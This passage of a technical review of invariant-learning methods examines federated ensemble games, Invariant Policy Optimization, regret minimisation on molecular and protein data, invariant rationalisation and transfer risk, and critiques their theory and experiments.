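Every version of the game beats federated averaging by a wide margin, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the game eliminates the spurious correlations. On Spurious CIFAR10, however, accuracy is close to chance, so these models seem to have learned very little about the objects. Two of the Spurious CIFAR10 figures are also uncertain, because for the same training accuracies the paper's first version gave 47.4% instead of 45.4% for the unmodified game with a fixed Φ, and 49.6% instead of 54.7% for simultaneous play with memory.

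On Coloured MNIST, the model that uses colour most strongly in reverse has the highest test accuracy, 68.3%. Adding memory and the fast update to this model lowers its test accuracy to 65.7% but makes it much less dependent on colour (63% and 66%, instead of 50% and 70%). Memory also narrows the gap in the other three comparisons on this dataset. These results are the best evidence that the changes bring the ensemble closer to ignoring colour, although they may do so only by changing where in the oscillation training stops.

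The best result on Desprites, 68.9%, has the same fault. It corresponds to about 51% on matching images and 71% on contradicting ones, and it exceeds the 67.0% of the 2020 reference network, which had no colour input.

Gupta and colleagues also applied LIME, a method that marks the parts of an image that influence a prediction. In their example, the model trained with federated averaging relied only on the background, while the model trained with the game used the digit's strokes and some of the background. One image is weak evidence about a whole model, but this result is consistent with the accuracy figures.

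### Communication rounds

The table gives the mean number of rounds needed to "reach equilibrium", in the paper's words.

| Method | Coloured Fashion MNIST | Spurious CIFAR10 | Coloured Desprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Φ, in turn | 158 | 340 | 368 |
| Fixed Φ, simultaneous, memory | 58 | 218 | 210 |
| Learned Φ, in turn | 455 | 558 | 629 |
| Learned Φ, simultaneous, memory, fast | 128 | 102 | 203 |

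The combined changes reduce the number of rounds by a factor of 1.6 to 5.4 compared with the unmodified game. Gupta and colleagues give no round counts for federated averaging, so the two can't be compared. The number of rounds also doesn't measure total computation, because the fast version processes each client's entire dataset in a representation round.

To see how the game scales, they divided Coloured MNIST among 2, 3, 5 or 10 clients, with colour misleading in between 10% and 30% of each client's images. The number of rounds rose sharply with the number of clients when clients took turns, but not when they moved simultaneously. Accuracy hardly changed. With a fixed Φ, increasing the number of clients from two to ten raised accuracy from 65.7% to 66.6% with turn-taking and from 66.6% to 67.5% with simultaneous moves. The clients all share one spurious feature, for which two environments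 are enough in theory, so the experiment tests how adding clients affects the number of rounds and accuracy, but not whether more clients can rule out more spurious features.

### Steadier training without an equilibrium

Memory made the oscillations less frequent, so that accuracy changed direction only about every 40 to 50 rounds instead of at every step. But Gupta and colleagues aimed only to reduce the oscillations, and they still stopped training at a chosen accuracy threshold in the low-accuracy state, as in 2020. They describe no separate test for an equilibrium, so the round counts probably measure how long training ran before this rule stopped it.

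With a fixed Φ, the rule can take effect after as many rounds as there are clients, whereas the 2020 runs had to last at least 234 steps. In the runs that ended after 58 rounds on average, each client had processed at most about 15,000 images, half of its data.

Like the 2020 models, the fixed-Φ models are not at an equilibrium of the game with unrestricted classifiers. On Coloured MNIST, their training accuracies are between 56% and 63%, and either client could do much better by changing its classifier so that the ensemble predicts from colour.

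In another experiment, each client took more steps per turn, which should bring it closer to a full best response. As the number of steps rose from about 2 to about 117 (one pass through the client's data), test accuracy on Coloured MNIST fell from 65.1 ± 1.6% to 57.0 ± 5.2%. Gupta and colleagues report that training converged at about 117 steps. By the same calculation as before, the model trained with that setting was right on about 54% of matching images and 57% of contradicting ones. It had largely stopped using colour in reverse, but had learned little about shape. If the method worked because clients approached their best responses, more local training should have raised accuracy.

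*FL Games* relies on guarantees about convergence and performance in new environments that Ahuja and colleagues proved for linear regression with bounded weights. Those guarantees do not cover neural networks, cross-entropy or responses to past choices. The smoother curves, fewer rounds and test accuracies are experimental results, and no theorem connects them to an invariant predictor.

*A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) describes the equilibrium of *FL Games* as the point where all local models become equivalent. Theorem 1 does not require the local models to be equivalent, since very different classifiers can average to the same invariant predictor. But the review is right that it is hard to tell whether the features found by such methods are causal.

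### Later work on games and separate classifiers

Recent federated methods with one classifier per client mostly aim to adapt to each client, rather than to find a predictor that is invariant across clients. In *Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation* (2026), clients share the body of the network but keep private output layers to absorb differences in how common each label is. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) also leaves the private classifiers unaveraged and compares them to identify similar clients. In *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew* (2026), clusters of similar clients train their own classifiers on a frozen representation, and each classifier is more accurate on its own domain than the shared one.

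Such methods would give each of the two clients in the regression example its own coefficient, 0.9 or −0.4. These coefficients are the best for those clients, but they provide no prediction rule for a new client with a different coefficient.

In *Multiplayer Federated Learning*, Yoon, Choudhury and Loizou (2025) treat federated learning as a game in which each client controls only its own action and has its own objective. Their method aims to reach an equilibrium with less communication. The ensemble game has this general form, but the clients' objectives in the general framework need not involve a shared predictor, so an equilibrium does not imply invariance. A better algorithm for finding equilibria would also not help on the full coloured images, because the game with unrestricted classifiers has no equilibrium there.

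Work that seeks invariance across clients has moved towards a single predictor. *Causality-inspired Federated Learning for Dynamic Spatio-Temporal Graphs* (2026) treats clients as environments and applies the original IRM condition to one shared classifier. *Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence* (2025) adds an invariance penalty. On a task derived from Coloured MNIST, it reports a 5% improvement over standard federated methods and a 2% improvement over the best competing method for new environments.

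## Reinforcement learning with one policy per domain

All the versions of the game so far use training data collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot produces its own data by acting. At each time step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, either directly or by giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward.

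Agents pick up spurious features too. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward is progress through a level. The agents relied heavily on the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, which correlate with progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target reward in training. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the mean reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.

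*Invariant Policy Optimization* (IPO; Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) adapts the ensemble game to reinforcement learning. Each training domain has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. A domain, called an environment in earlier sections, determines how the world responds to actions, what the agent observes and what earns a reward. In the paper's main example, a robot has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The colour of the key defines the domain, and each domain contains many layouts, with the key, door and goal in different places. The aim is a high reward in the worst domain that could occur, even if it is absent from training.

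### From classifiers to policies

Let Rᵈ now stand for the expected total reward in domain d, so that higher is better. An invariant policy consists of a representation Φ and a policy π on top of it that is the best choice in every training domain:

> maximise over Φ and π:  Σ_d Rᵈ(π∘Φ)
>
> subject to:  π ∈ argmax over π′ of Rᵈ(π′∘Φ), for every training domain d

In the game, each of the m domains chooses its own policy π_d, and the agent uses the average π̄. With S_d for the sum of the other domains' policies, the constraint becomes:

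> π_d ∈ argmax over v of Rᵈ( ((v + S_d)/m) ∘ Φ ), for every training domain d

If the loss is the negative of the reward, the game is exactly the classification game. Sonar and colleagues therefore say that the results of Ahuja and colleagues carry over, so the game's equilibria correspond to the invariant policies. They add that many kinds of policy, including linear functions and ReLU networks of arbitrary depth, meet the technical assumptions.

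### How much of the theorem carries over

A policy affects what the agent encounters next, whereas a classifier's predictions do not change its test data. When domain 1 changes its policy, the average policy changes, so the agent visits different situations in domain 2 as well. Theorem 1 still holds because its proof compares only the scores of complete ensemble predictors, and Rᵈ already includes a policy's effect on which situations the agent visits. If some policy π′ is better than the average in domain d, the domain can play m·π′ − S_d and obtain the full reward of π′.

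That step requires outputs that are closed under addition and scaling, and probabilities are not. For discrete actions, Sonar and colleagues therefore average the scores before applying softmax, as the classification game does.

Scores create a different difficulty, because the game can lack an equilibrium even when the domains agree completely. Suppose there is one decision, and the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0 in both domains. Raising the score of the right action always increases the expected reward, so no finite score is best. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and Theorem 1 holds only because there is no invariant policy in this class either. Noisy labels prevent this in Coloured MNIST, where the best probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, a small bonus for randomness can do the same. With a bonus of 0.01 times the entropy of the average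 policy, the best difference between the two actions' scores in this example is 100.

For continuous actions, such as the forces a robot arm applies, each policy outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, and the game averages both. Means satisfy closure, but standard deviations do not, because they cannot be negative. If both policies output a standard deviation of 1, one of them would have to switch to −0.4 to bring the average down to 0.3. An equilibrium can therefore suit only one domain. For example, if the best standard deviation is 0.1 in domain 1 and 1 in domain 2, domain 2's policy can output almost 2 while domain 1's outputs the lowest value allowed, so the average is 1. Averaging the logarithms of the standard deviations would restore closure.

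In reinforcement learning, the argument for approximating networks needs the additional assumption that a small change in the policy changes the total reward only slightly. In classification, a network that is close to a better classifier on average has a similar loss, but a policy that differs slightly from a better one can lead the agent into unfamiliar situations, where errors accumulate. The assumption holds for softmax policies with bounded rewards and episodes of limited length.

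An equilibrium is usually not guaranteed to exist, because Theorem 3 requires a loss that is convex in the weights, and total reward is rarely concave in them, even for linear policies. Suppose a car must steer around an obstacle, and steering angles of −1 and +1 are both safe. If one domain's policy steers at −1 and the other's at +1, the average is 0 and the car crashes. This is not an equilibrium, because tripling either policy's angle would move the average to a safe angle. But if every angle near 0 leads to the same crash, small changes do not improve the reward, and gradient training may get stuck there.

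Training can also stall because the agent never tries the better actions. A robot that never finds the key gets no reward in any domain, so it has no information about how to improve. Training can then settle on its policy as if it were an equilibrium, although switching any one domain's policy to one that opens the door could increase the reward in that domain.

### The training procedure

The domains take turns, as in the image experiments. In each turn, the agent acts in domain d with the average policy, and an update changes only π_d to raise the reward there. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. A second network, the critic, predicts the expected outcome. PPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of an action, so π_d cannot reach m·π′ − S_d in a single update.

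The final version of the algorithm fixes Φ to the identity, as F-IRM does. An earlier version also allowed updating Φ between rounds, as V-IRM does, to raise the total reward. All three experiments use the fixed Φ, so they do not test whether the game can learn an invariant representation.

Sonar and colleagues defend the identity by pointing out that the policy itself can extract the relevant part of the observation. If that part determines the best action, a policy that uses it alone is optimal in every training domain. But nothing in the game favours this policy over others that do equally well in training and use the distractors.

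### A control problem with distractors

The first experiment adapts a benchmark by Song and colleagues based on the linear quadratic regulator, a classic control problem. The state s consists of 20 numbers and changes at each step to As + Ba, where a is the action. The agent has to bring the state towards zero, and its cost is the sum of the squared states and actions over time. Its observation has two parts:

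> W_c·s, which has 20 numbers and is the same function of the state in every domain
>
> W_d·s, which usually has 1,000 numbers and uses a different random matrix in each domain

Each part determines the complete state, but a policy that relies on the second part fails when W_d changes. The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the observation, trained here with gradient descent instead of PPO. In IPO, K is the average of one matrix per domain.

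The table gives the mean cost in new domains over ten runs. One baseline trains a single matrix on the combined cost of all the training domains. The other trains a product of two matrices, which Song and colleagues had found to reduce reliance on distractors. A policy with direct access to the state has a cost of 32.1. The last two rows are calculated from these figures.

| | 2 domains | 3 domains | 4 domains | 5 domains | 10 domains |
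|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 97.7 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Two matrices | 86.2 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO | 78.8 | 64.8 | 57.7 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Excess cost over 32.1, gradient descent ÷ IPO | 1.40 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.30 | 3.31 |
| Square root of number of domains | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 3.16 |

IPO clearly does best here, but invariance is unlikely to be the reason. The best action for a given state is the same in every domain, and with so many distractors, infinitely many matrices produce that action in all the training domains. Some of them ignore the reliable part of the observation. Counting equations shows that, for random W_d, ruling out every policy that uses the distractors takes 51 training domains with 1,000 distractors and six with 100. The experiments had at most ten domains with 1,000 distractors, and two in every other case. Rosenfeld and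 colleagues found the same shortage of environments in classification.

If gradient descent on the combined cost reaches the minimum, it also produces an invariant policy, because the policy at the minimum is optimal in every training domain. By Theorem 1, identical copies of that policy are an equilibrium of the game, so the equilibrium condition cannot explain why IPO's policy has a lower cost in a new domain.

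The starting weights are a better explanation. Song and colleagues prove for a one-step version of the problem that gradient descent from random Gaussian weights cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on the distractors. The training observations cover only some directions in the space of possible observations, so the weights in the other directions keep their random starting values. These leftover weights disturb the agent in a new domain. IPO averages m matrices, and if they start from independent random values, the leftover weights in the average are smaller by a factor of √m.

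The last two rows of the table agree closely with this factor. With two domains and 100 to 2,000 distractors, the ratio of excess costs stays between 1.36 and 1.52, also near √2. Sonar and colleagues do not suggest this link, which is inferred from the published figures. The match may be partly coincidence, because the excess cost need not be proportional to the leftover weights. For small weights it should grow with their square, which would make the ratio m.

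The two methods differ little apart from their starting weights. With linear policies and plain gradient steps, the average moves exactly as a single matrix would if it were trained on the domains in turn with a smaller step, as in the calculation for language models. The experiments used Adam, so the equivalence is only approximate, and IPO's learning rate was half that of the baselines. A good control would train m matrices separately on the combined objective, from independent starting weights, and then average them. If this ensemble performed as well as IPO, the game would not have contributed to IPO's performance.

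IPO did not have the lowest cost in every comparison. With two domains and 100 distractors, the two-matrix baseline had a cost of 50.9 and IPO 56.5. With 2,000 distractors, the baseline's cost was 105.1 and IPO's was 93.0.

### Coloured keys

In the second experiment, the robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid and sees three numbers for each nearby square, which give the object's type, colour and state, such as open or closed. It earns 1 − 0.9t/250 for reaching the goal after t steps and nothing if it takes more than 250. Training used 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green. The test used 50 layouts with grey keys. The door always matched the key's colour. The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation over ten runs.

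| Method | Red (training) | Green (training) | Grey (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on both domains together | 0.94 ± 0.004 | 0.94 ± 0.005 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| IPO | 0.94 ± 0.003 | 0.94 ± 0.003 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

The difference of 0.05 at test is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The lower variation between runs is more convincing, but averaging two networks often makes their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs more stable, even without a game. IPO also had twice as many policy networks as PPO and half the learning rate. The experiment again lacks a plain ensemble of two policies as a control.

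The robot should fetch the key whatever its colour, so colour does not predict the right action better in one training domain than in the other, and is not a spurious feature in the sense of Coloured MNIST. A policy that handles red keys in one way, green keys in another and fails with every other colour would be optimal in both training domains, and so invariant. The difficulty is extrapolating to unseen colours. The grid codes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, and Sonar and colleagues chose grey because its code is furthest from those seen in training. The equilibrium condition does not constrain how the networks respond to a code of 5.

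### Doors with different hinges

In the third experiment, a simulated robot with a hook opens doors whose physical properties vary. After training on doors with low hinge friction, PPO tended to push with the outside of the hook, while IPO learned to hook the door properly. Sonar and colleagues report that IPO also generalised better to unseen doors.

The change in technique is interesting, but the task has no distracting feature for the policy to ignore. Friction changes how the door responds to force. Sonar and colleagues require training domains to differ only in ways that leave the best actions unaffected, but a stiffer hinge may well need a stronger pull. If so, and if the robot cannot observe the friction, no single policy is optimal in every domain. A policy that works tolerably in all of them may be the most useful, but it would not be an equilibrium of the unrestricted game. IPO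 also used half of PPO's learning rate, which could itself affect which technique the robot learns.

### When invariance matters for a policy

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) cites IPO among recent work whose use of causality and invariance has unclear benefits. It studies a simpler problem, the contextual bandit, in which the agent's action does not affect the next situation. The distribution of the observed and hidden variables can change between environments, but the rule that produces the reward from those variables and the action stays fixed.

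They argue that invariance matters only if some relevant variables are hidden. If the agent observes everything that affects the reward, the best action for a given observation is the same in every environment, and ordinary training can find it. With hidden variables, an observed feature can indicate different things in different environments, and a policy may do better by ignoring it. They show that an optimal invariant policy then generalises to new environments under suitable assumptions.

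By this criterion, the control and key tasks do not need invariance, because the observations already contain everything relevant to the best action. The tasks are difficult because new domains produce observations unlike any in training. Saengkyongam and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that every observation can occur in every environment. A better test of IPO would hide a relevant variable and include a feature whose relation to that variable changes between domains.

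Saengkyongam and colleagues also show that invariance is harder to check for policies than for classifiers. Suppose the reward for a given action depends on a stable feature in the same way in every environment, but the agent that collected the data also used an unstable feature to choose its actions. The average reward given the stable feature may then differ between environments only because the agent acted differently. Their test corrects for the policy that collected the data. Anyone checking a representation on episodes from IPO's average policy would need a similar correction, because the policy can use every part of the observation when Φ is fixed to the identity.

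There seems to be no published replication of the IPO experiments, and related work has taken other approaches. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) combines the IRMv1 penalty with four methods that learn a policy from demonstrations, but it does not train a separate policy for each domain. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also considers both differences between domains and hidden variables, but it learns from a fixed dataset, so the policy being trained cannot change the data.

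## Environment-specific predictors used as a test of the representation

Predictors trained for single environments can be useful without being averaged. If the best predictor for one environment does badly in another on the same features, the representation is probably not invariant. Three methods use this comparison to train the representation. Like BLOC-IRM, they discard the environment-specific predictors after training and keep one shared predictor, but they do not force the environment-specific predictors to agree.

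### The regret of a representation

Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*, developed regret minimisation to predict the properties of molecules and proteins. For each training environment e, the method trains two auxiliary predictors on the representation Φ, both from the same class F:

> with e only:  fₑ ∈ argmin over h in F of Rᵉ(h∘Φ)
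>
> without e:  f₋ₑ ∈ argmin over h in F of Σ Rᵏ(h∘Φ), summed over every environment k except e

The regret is the difference between their losses on e's data:

> regretₑ(Φ) = Rᵉ(f₋ₑ∘Φ) − Rᵉ(fₑ∘Φ)

The regret cannot be negative if fₑ has reached its minimum, because both predictors belong to F and fₑ then has the lowest loss on e's data of any predictor in F. If training stops too early, f₋ₑ may do better than fₑ, and the measured regret is then negative.

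The complete objective adds the regrets to the ordinary training loss of the shared predictor f:

> minimise over Φ and f:  Σₑ Rᵉ(f∘Φ) + λ · Σₑ regretₑ(Φ)

The regret uses f₋ₑ, which has not trained on e's data, so it simulates applying the model to a new environment. A more obvious penalty, the gap between f's loss in e and the lowest loss possible there, would not do this because f has already trained on e's data.

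### The training procedure

Training is again a game in which all the players update at once. Each step draws a batch from every environment. Each fₑ takes a gradient step to lower its loss on e, each f₋ₑ does the same on the other environments, and f lowers the total loss. Φ lowers the total loss plus λ times the regrets, so it has to make the features better for f₋ₑ and worse for fₑ.

A gradient reversal layer between Φ and fₑ makes this possible in a single pass. It passes the features to fₑ unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. As a result, fₑ learns to reduce its loss as usual, while the reversed gradient moves Φ in the direction that raises that loss.

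### Disagreement as a training signal

Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and variance v in two environments, where its best coefficients are a₁ and a₂. Under squared error, a coefficient b adds v(b − aₑ)² to the loss in environment e. The predictor trained without environment 1 has the coefficient a₂, so

> regret₁ = v(a₂ − a₁)² − v(a₁ − a₁)² = v(a₁ − a₂)²

and regret₂ is the same. For the spurious feature X₂ in the earlier two-feature example, with variance 1 and best coefficients 0.9 and −0.4, the regret is 1.69 in each environment.

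In the unbounded ensemble game, this disagreement rules out an equilibrium. When environment-specific predictors are instead used to test the representation, each can reach its own optimum, and the disagreement becomes a finite penalty that Φ can remove by dropping the feature.

Whether it is better to drop X₂ depends on λ. If Φ keeps X₂, the best shared coefficient is 0.25, which adds 0.845 to the total loss, and the two regrets add 3.38λ. Dropping X₂ adds 0.97, so it is better once λ exceeds about 0.04. If the best coefficients in the two environments were 0.9 and 0.4, λ would have to exceed about 1.7. Jin and colleagues tried only λ = 0.01 and 0.1 in their experiments, so the method may keep a spurious feature whose coefficient varies only moderately.

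Making a feature weaker does not lower its regret if the predictors can compensate. If Φ multiplies X₂ by c, their best coefficients become 0.9/c and −0.4/c, and the regret stays at 1.69 until c is exactly zero. Jin and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their training procedure still pushes c down, because it holds the predictors fixed while it computes the update of Φ. If the predictors for the two environments have coefficients p and q, the regrets add up to

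> 2c(p − q)(a₁ − a₂)

When c = 1 and both predictors are at their optima, the derivative of this expression with respect to c is 3.38, so a gradient descent step lowers c.

### Zero regret and invariance

With two environments, zero regret means that the best predictor for one is also optimal for the other. Jin and colleagues prove their comparison with IRM only for two environments, but a short argument extends it to any number.

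If the regret in e is zero, f₋ₑ minimises both the loss in e and the combined loss on the other environments. The lowest total loss is therefore the sum of these two minima, and any predictor that achieves it must be optimal in e. If the regret is zero in every environment, the predictor with the lowest total loss is optimal in all of them and is therefore invariant.

The converse is false, because a representation can satisfy the IRM constraint but fail Jin and colleagues' strict condition, which requires every best predictor for the other environments to be optimal in e. In an example from the paper, the label depends only on whether X₂ is positive, and the second environment is a copy of the first, shifted along X₁. If Φ passes on both features, the correct rule is optimal in both environments, so Φ satisfies the IRM constraint. But a slanted line can also separate the classes perfectly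 in the first environment and make mistakes in the second, so Φ fails the strict condition. The penalty used in training is weaker than this condition because it applies only to the one predictor that training finds.

The stricter condition matters when the input reveals its environment, as a molecule's structure does. Jin and colleagues prove that if Φ then keeps all the information about the label, the best ERM predictor on Φ already satisfies the IRM constraint. Sheth and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a deep network evades IRM by learning representations that do not overlap between domains. The regret can expose such a representation because f₋ₑ was not trained on e's features. But if the features do not overlap at all, the training data do not determine what f₋ₑ predicts in e, so the regret depends on how the network extrapolates.

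Zero regret also does not guarantee that a predictor will work in new environments. In the earlier Gaussian example, the sum of two spurious features has the same best coefficient in both training environments, so its regret is zero. But a predictor that uses this sum is right only 8% of the time in the new environment.

### Molecules and proteins

Jin and colleagues divided molecules into environments by scaffold, the core of a molecule without its side chains. In one toxicity dataset, 75% of the 1,600 scaffolds occur in only one molecule, so treating each scaffold as an environment would leave most environments with a single example. The basic method therefore groups the training data into two environments.

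A structured version also uses the individual scaffolds. It trains a classifier to recognise the scaffold from Φ's features, then shifts the features in the direction that makes the scaffold harder to recognise. It adds a second regret for the shifted features, which compares f₋ₑ with a new predictor trained on the shifted features of e.

The main test used QM9, a dataset of 134,000 compounds with 12 quantum-chemical properties. The models were trained on molecules with at most seven atoms and tested on molecules with nine. The seven-atom molecules formed one of the two environments. The table gives mean absolute errors over five runs for five of the properties. CrossGrad is another method that shifts the features using a scaffold classifier.

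| Method | Polarisability | Spatial extent | Heat capacity | Internal energy | Energy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 13.08 | 352.8 | 5.34 | 67.2 | 0.014 |
| IRM | 13.16 | 368.6 | 5.33 | 67.7 | 0.015 |
| Regret minimisation | 12.99 | 328.4 | 4.86 | 60.3 | 0.012 |
| CrossGrad | 12.79 | 351.7 | 5.24 | 63.8 | 0.014 |
| Structured regret minimisation | 11.54 | 279.9 | 3.91 | 51.3 | 0.016 |

The basic method reduced the error by about 7% to 12% on six properties, compared with the best method that used the same two environments. But four of the six are closely related measures of energy, so their improvements are not independent. The structured version beat all the baselines on eight properties but was worse than ERM on the other four, including the energy gap. Jin and colleagues report an average error of 41.7 for the structured version and 52.3 for CrossGrad, but this average mixes properties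 with different units, and spatial extent accounts for more than half of it.

On three medicinal-chemistry datasets, the basic method did about as well as the baselines. The structured version did better on all three, most clearly at predicting activity against HIV, where it scored 0.735 compared with 0.644 (0.5 is random ranking). On proteins, regret minimisation identified the structural class correctly 23.8% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the best baseline, a difference of about 11 of the 718 test proteins. For protein stability, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements rose from 0.770 to 0.793.

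These experiments test extrapolation, and none identifies a spurious feature that the model stopped using. On QM9, f₋ₑ for the seven-atom environment learns from smaller molecules and predicts for larger ones, much as the final model does at test time. This practice at extrapolating may explain the improvement, but holding out environments is not enough by itself. MLDG, a baseline that also simulates new environments during training, had larger errors than ERM on the first four properties in the table.

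### Predictors with and without the environment's identity

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, compare two predictors that train on all the environments. Their aim is to find a rationale, a short extract Z that is enough to predict the label Y of a text. One predictor receives only the extract, and the other also receives the environment's identity E. If the extract is invariant, E adds no information about Y, which in terms of entropy means

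> H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

With sufficiently flexible predictors and cross-entropy loss, these entropies are the lowest losses the two predictors can reach. The network that selects the extract therefore minimises

> L_blind + λ · h(L_blind − L_aware)

where L_blind and L_aware are the losses without and with the environment's identity, and h is an increasing function such as h(t) = t. In the regression example, the blind predictor would use the coefficient 0.25 for X₂. The gap would then be 0.42 on average over the two environments, a quarter of the regret, because 0.25 lies halfway between the two best coefficients.

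In the main experiment, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to film reviews. The punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but 10% and 30% in the two test environments. A standard method selected the punctuation in 78% of the test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy. Invariant rationalisation never selected it and reached 87.1%.

The penalty needs a large weight here. If punctuation were the only evidence, using it would lower the cross-entropy by 0.19 compared with guessing, while the gap between the two predictors would be only 0.03. With h(t) = t, λ would have to be about six before it was better to leave out the punctuation. To choose λ, Chang and colleagues relied on validation reviews in which the shortcut did not work because punctuation was unrelated to the label.

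The comparison fails if the extract reveals the environment. *RORA* (2024), a study of how to evaluate written explanations, considers a clue that reveals the label in one environment and is masked in the other. A single predictor can use the clue where it is visible and ignore it elsewhere, so knowing the environment adds nothing and the gap is zero. Regret minimisation would probably detect the clue, because a predictor trained only on masked text would not have learned to use it. *RORA* recommends replacing the masked environment with one of natural-looking text in which the clue has a different relation to the label.

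A later method for regression, from *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), has stronger guarantees. It gives each environment a test function that detects patterns in the shared predictor's errors. With unrestricted test functions, the penalty is half the mean squared distance between the shared prediction and the environment's own best prediction from the same variables, summed over environments. Gu, Fang and colleagues prove that the method can recover the invariant variables from as few as two environments if those environments differ enough. But the method only selects among measured variables, so the guarantee does not cover features learned from pixels or text.

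### One environment's classifier in another

Xu and Jaakkola (2021), in *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, train the best classifier for each environment and score it in whichever other environment it does worst. Their objective, transfer risk, is

> minimise over Φ:  Σ_Q max over P ≠ Q of Rᴾ(w_Q∘Φ)

where w_Q is the best classifier on Φ for environment Q. With two environments, this equals the sum of the regrets plus the lowest loss possible on Φ in each environment.

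Minimising transfer risk does not always remove a spurious feature. If the best coefficients on X₂ in two environments are 0.9 and −0.4, keeping X₂ adds 3.38 to the transfer risk and dropping it adds 0.97, so Φ should drop it. If they are 0.9 and 0.4, keeping X₂ adds 0.5 and dropping it still adds 0.97, so Φ should keep it. Xu and Jaakkola describe their criterion as a criterion for robustness, not invariance.

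They prove that a predictor can almost satisfy IRMv1 and still have a high transfer risk. Their proof adapts a construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the representation hides the spurious features inside large balls around the training data. The adapted version leaves out the balls around one environment. With balls around all the environments, the classifiers would disagree only on very rare inputs, so transfer risk should also be low. The theorem therefore shows that transfer risk detects one kind of failure that IRMv1 misses, but not that it detects the failure in Rosenfeld and colleagues' original construction.

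On PACS, the method averaged 77.5% accuracy on held-out environments, compared with 74.1% for both ERM and IRM and 76.4% for MLDG. Its accuracy was still 76.9% when Xu and Jaakkola ignored how a change in Φ would alter the best classifiers.

*Predict then Interpolate* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021) uses a classifier's mistakes in another environment more directly. It separates the examples that a classifier trained on another environment gets right from those it gets wrong, because the mistakes show which correlations are unstable. It then trains a model to do well on the mixture of the two groups that gives it the highest loss.

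### Cost and memorisation

With m environments, regret minimisation trains 2m auxiliary predictors, and the structured version adds m more and a scaffold classifier. In the molecule experiments, the shared and auxiliary predictors are small networks on top of a common representation Φ, and only the shared predictor is needed after training. Invariant rationalisation needs two predictors regardless of the number of environments.

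Transfer risk is harder to optimise than regret. Each step picks one environment at random and requires the best classifier for it, whereas regret minimisation only moves its auxiliary predictors by one gradient step. The full gradient of transfer risk also involves the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, and the computation needed to find this inverse exactly grows with the cube of the number of classifier weights. Xu and Jaakkola use an approximation that needs less computation, but acknowledge that it can vary widely when batches are small.

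Memorisation weakens all of these comparisons. In invariant rationalisation, if both predictors fit every training label, both losses and the gap between them are zero, whichever words the extract contains. The first version of the regret paper, *Domain Extrapolation via Regret Minimization* (2020), claims that its criterion does not collapse in this way. The claim is plausible if only the predictors memorise, because f₋ₑ has not trained on e's labels. But if fₑ has memorised them, the regret also includes label noise. On Coloured MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are flipped, even a representation that passed on only the digit's shape would then have a regret of at least 0.56 under cross-entropy.

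A large enough Φ can make the regret penalty ineffective too. Φ is trained on the labels of every environment, so it could memorise them and pass them on as a feature. Every auxiliary predictor would then use this feature in the same way, and the regret would be zero whatever the model predicted on new inputs. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves for a linear problem with two environments that fitting the training data perfectly can make invariance impossible, even if the learning algorithm is told which environment each example came from.
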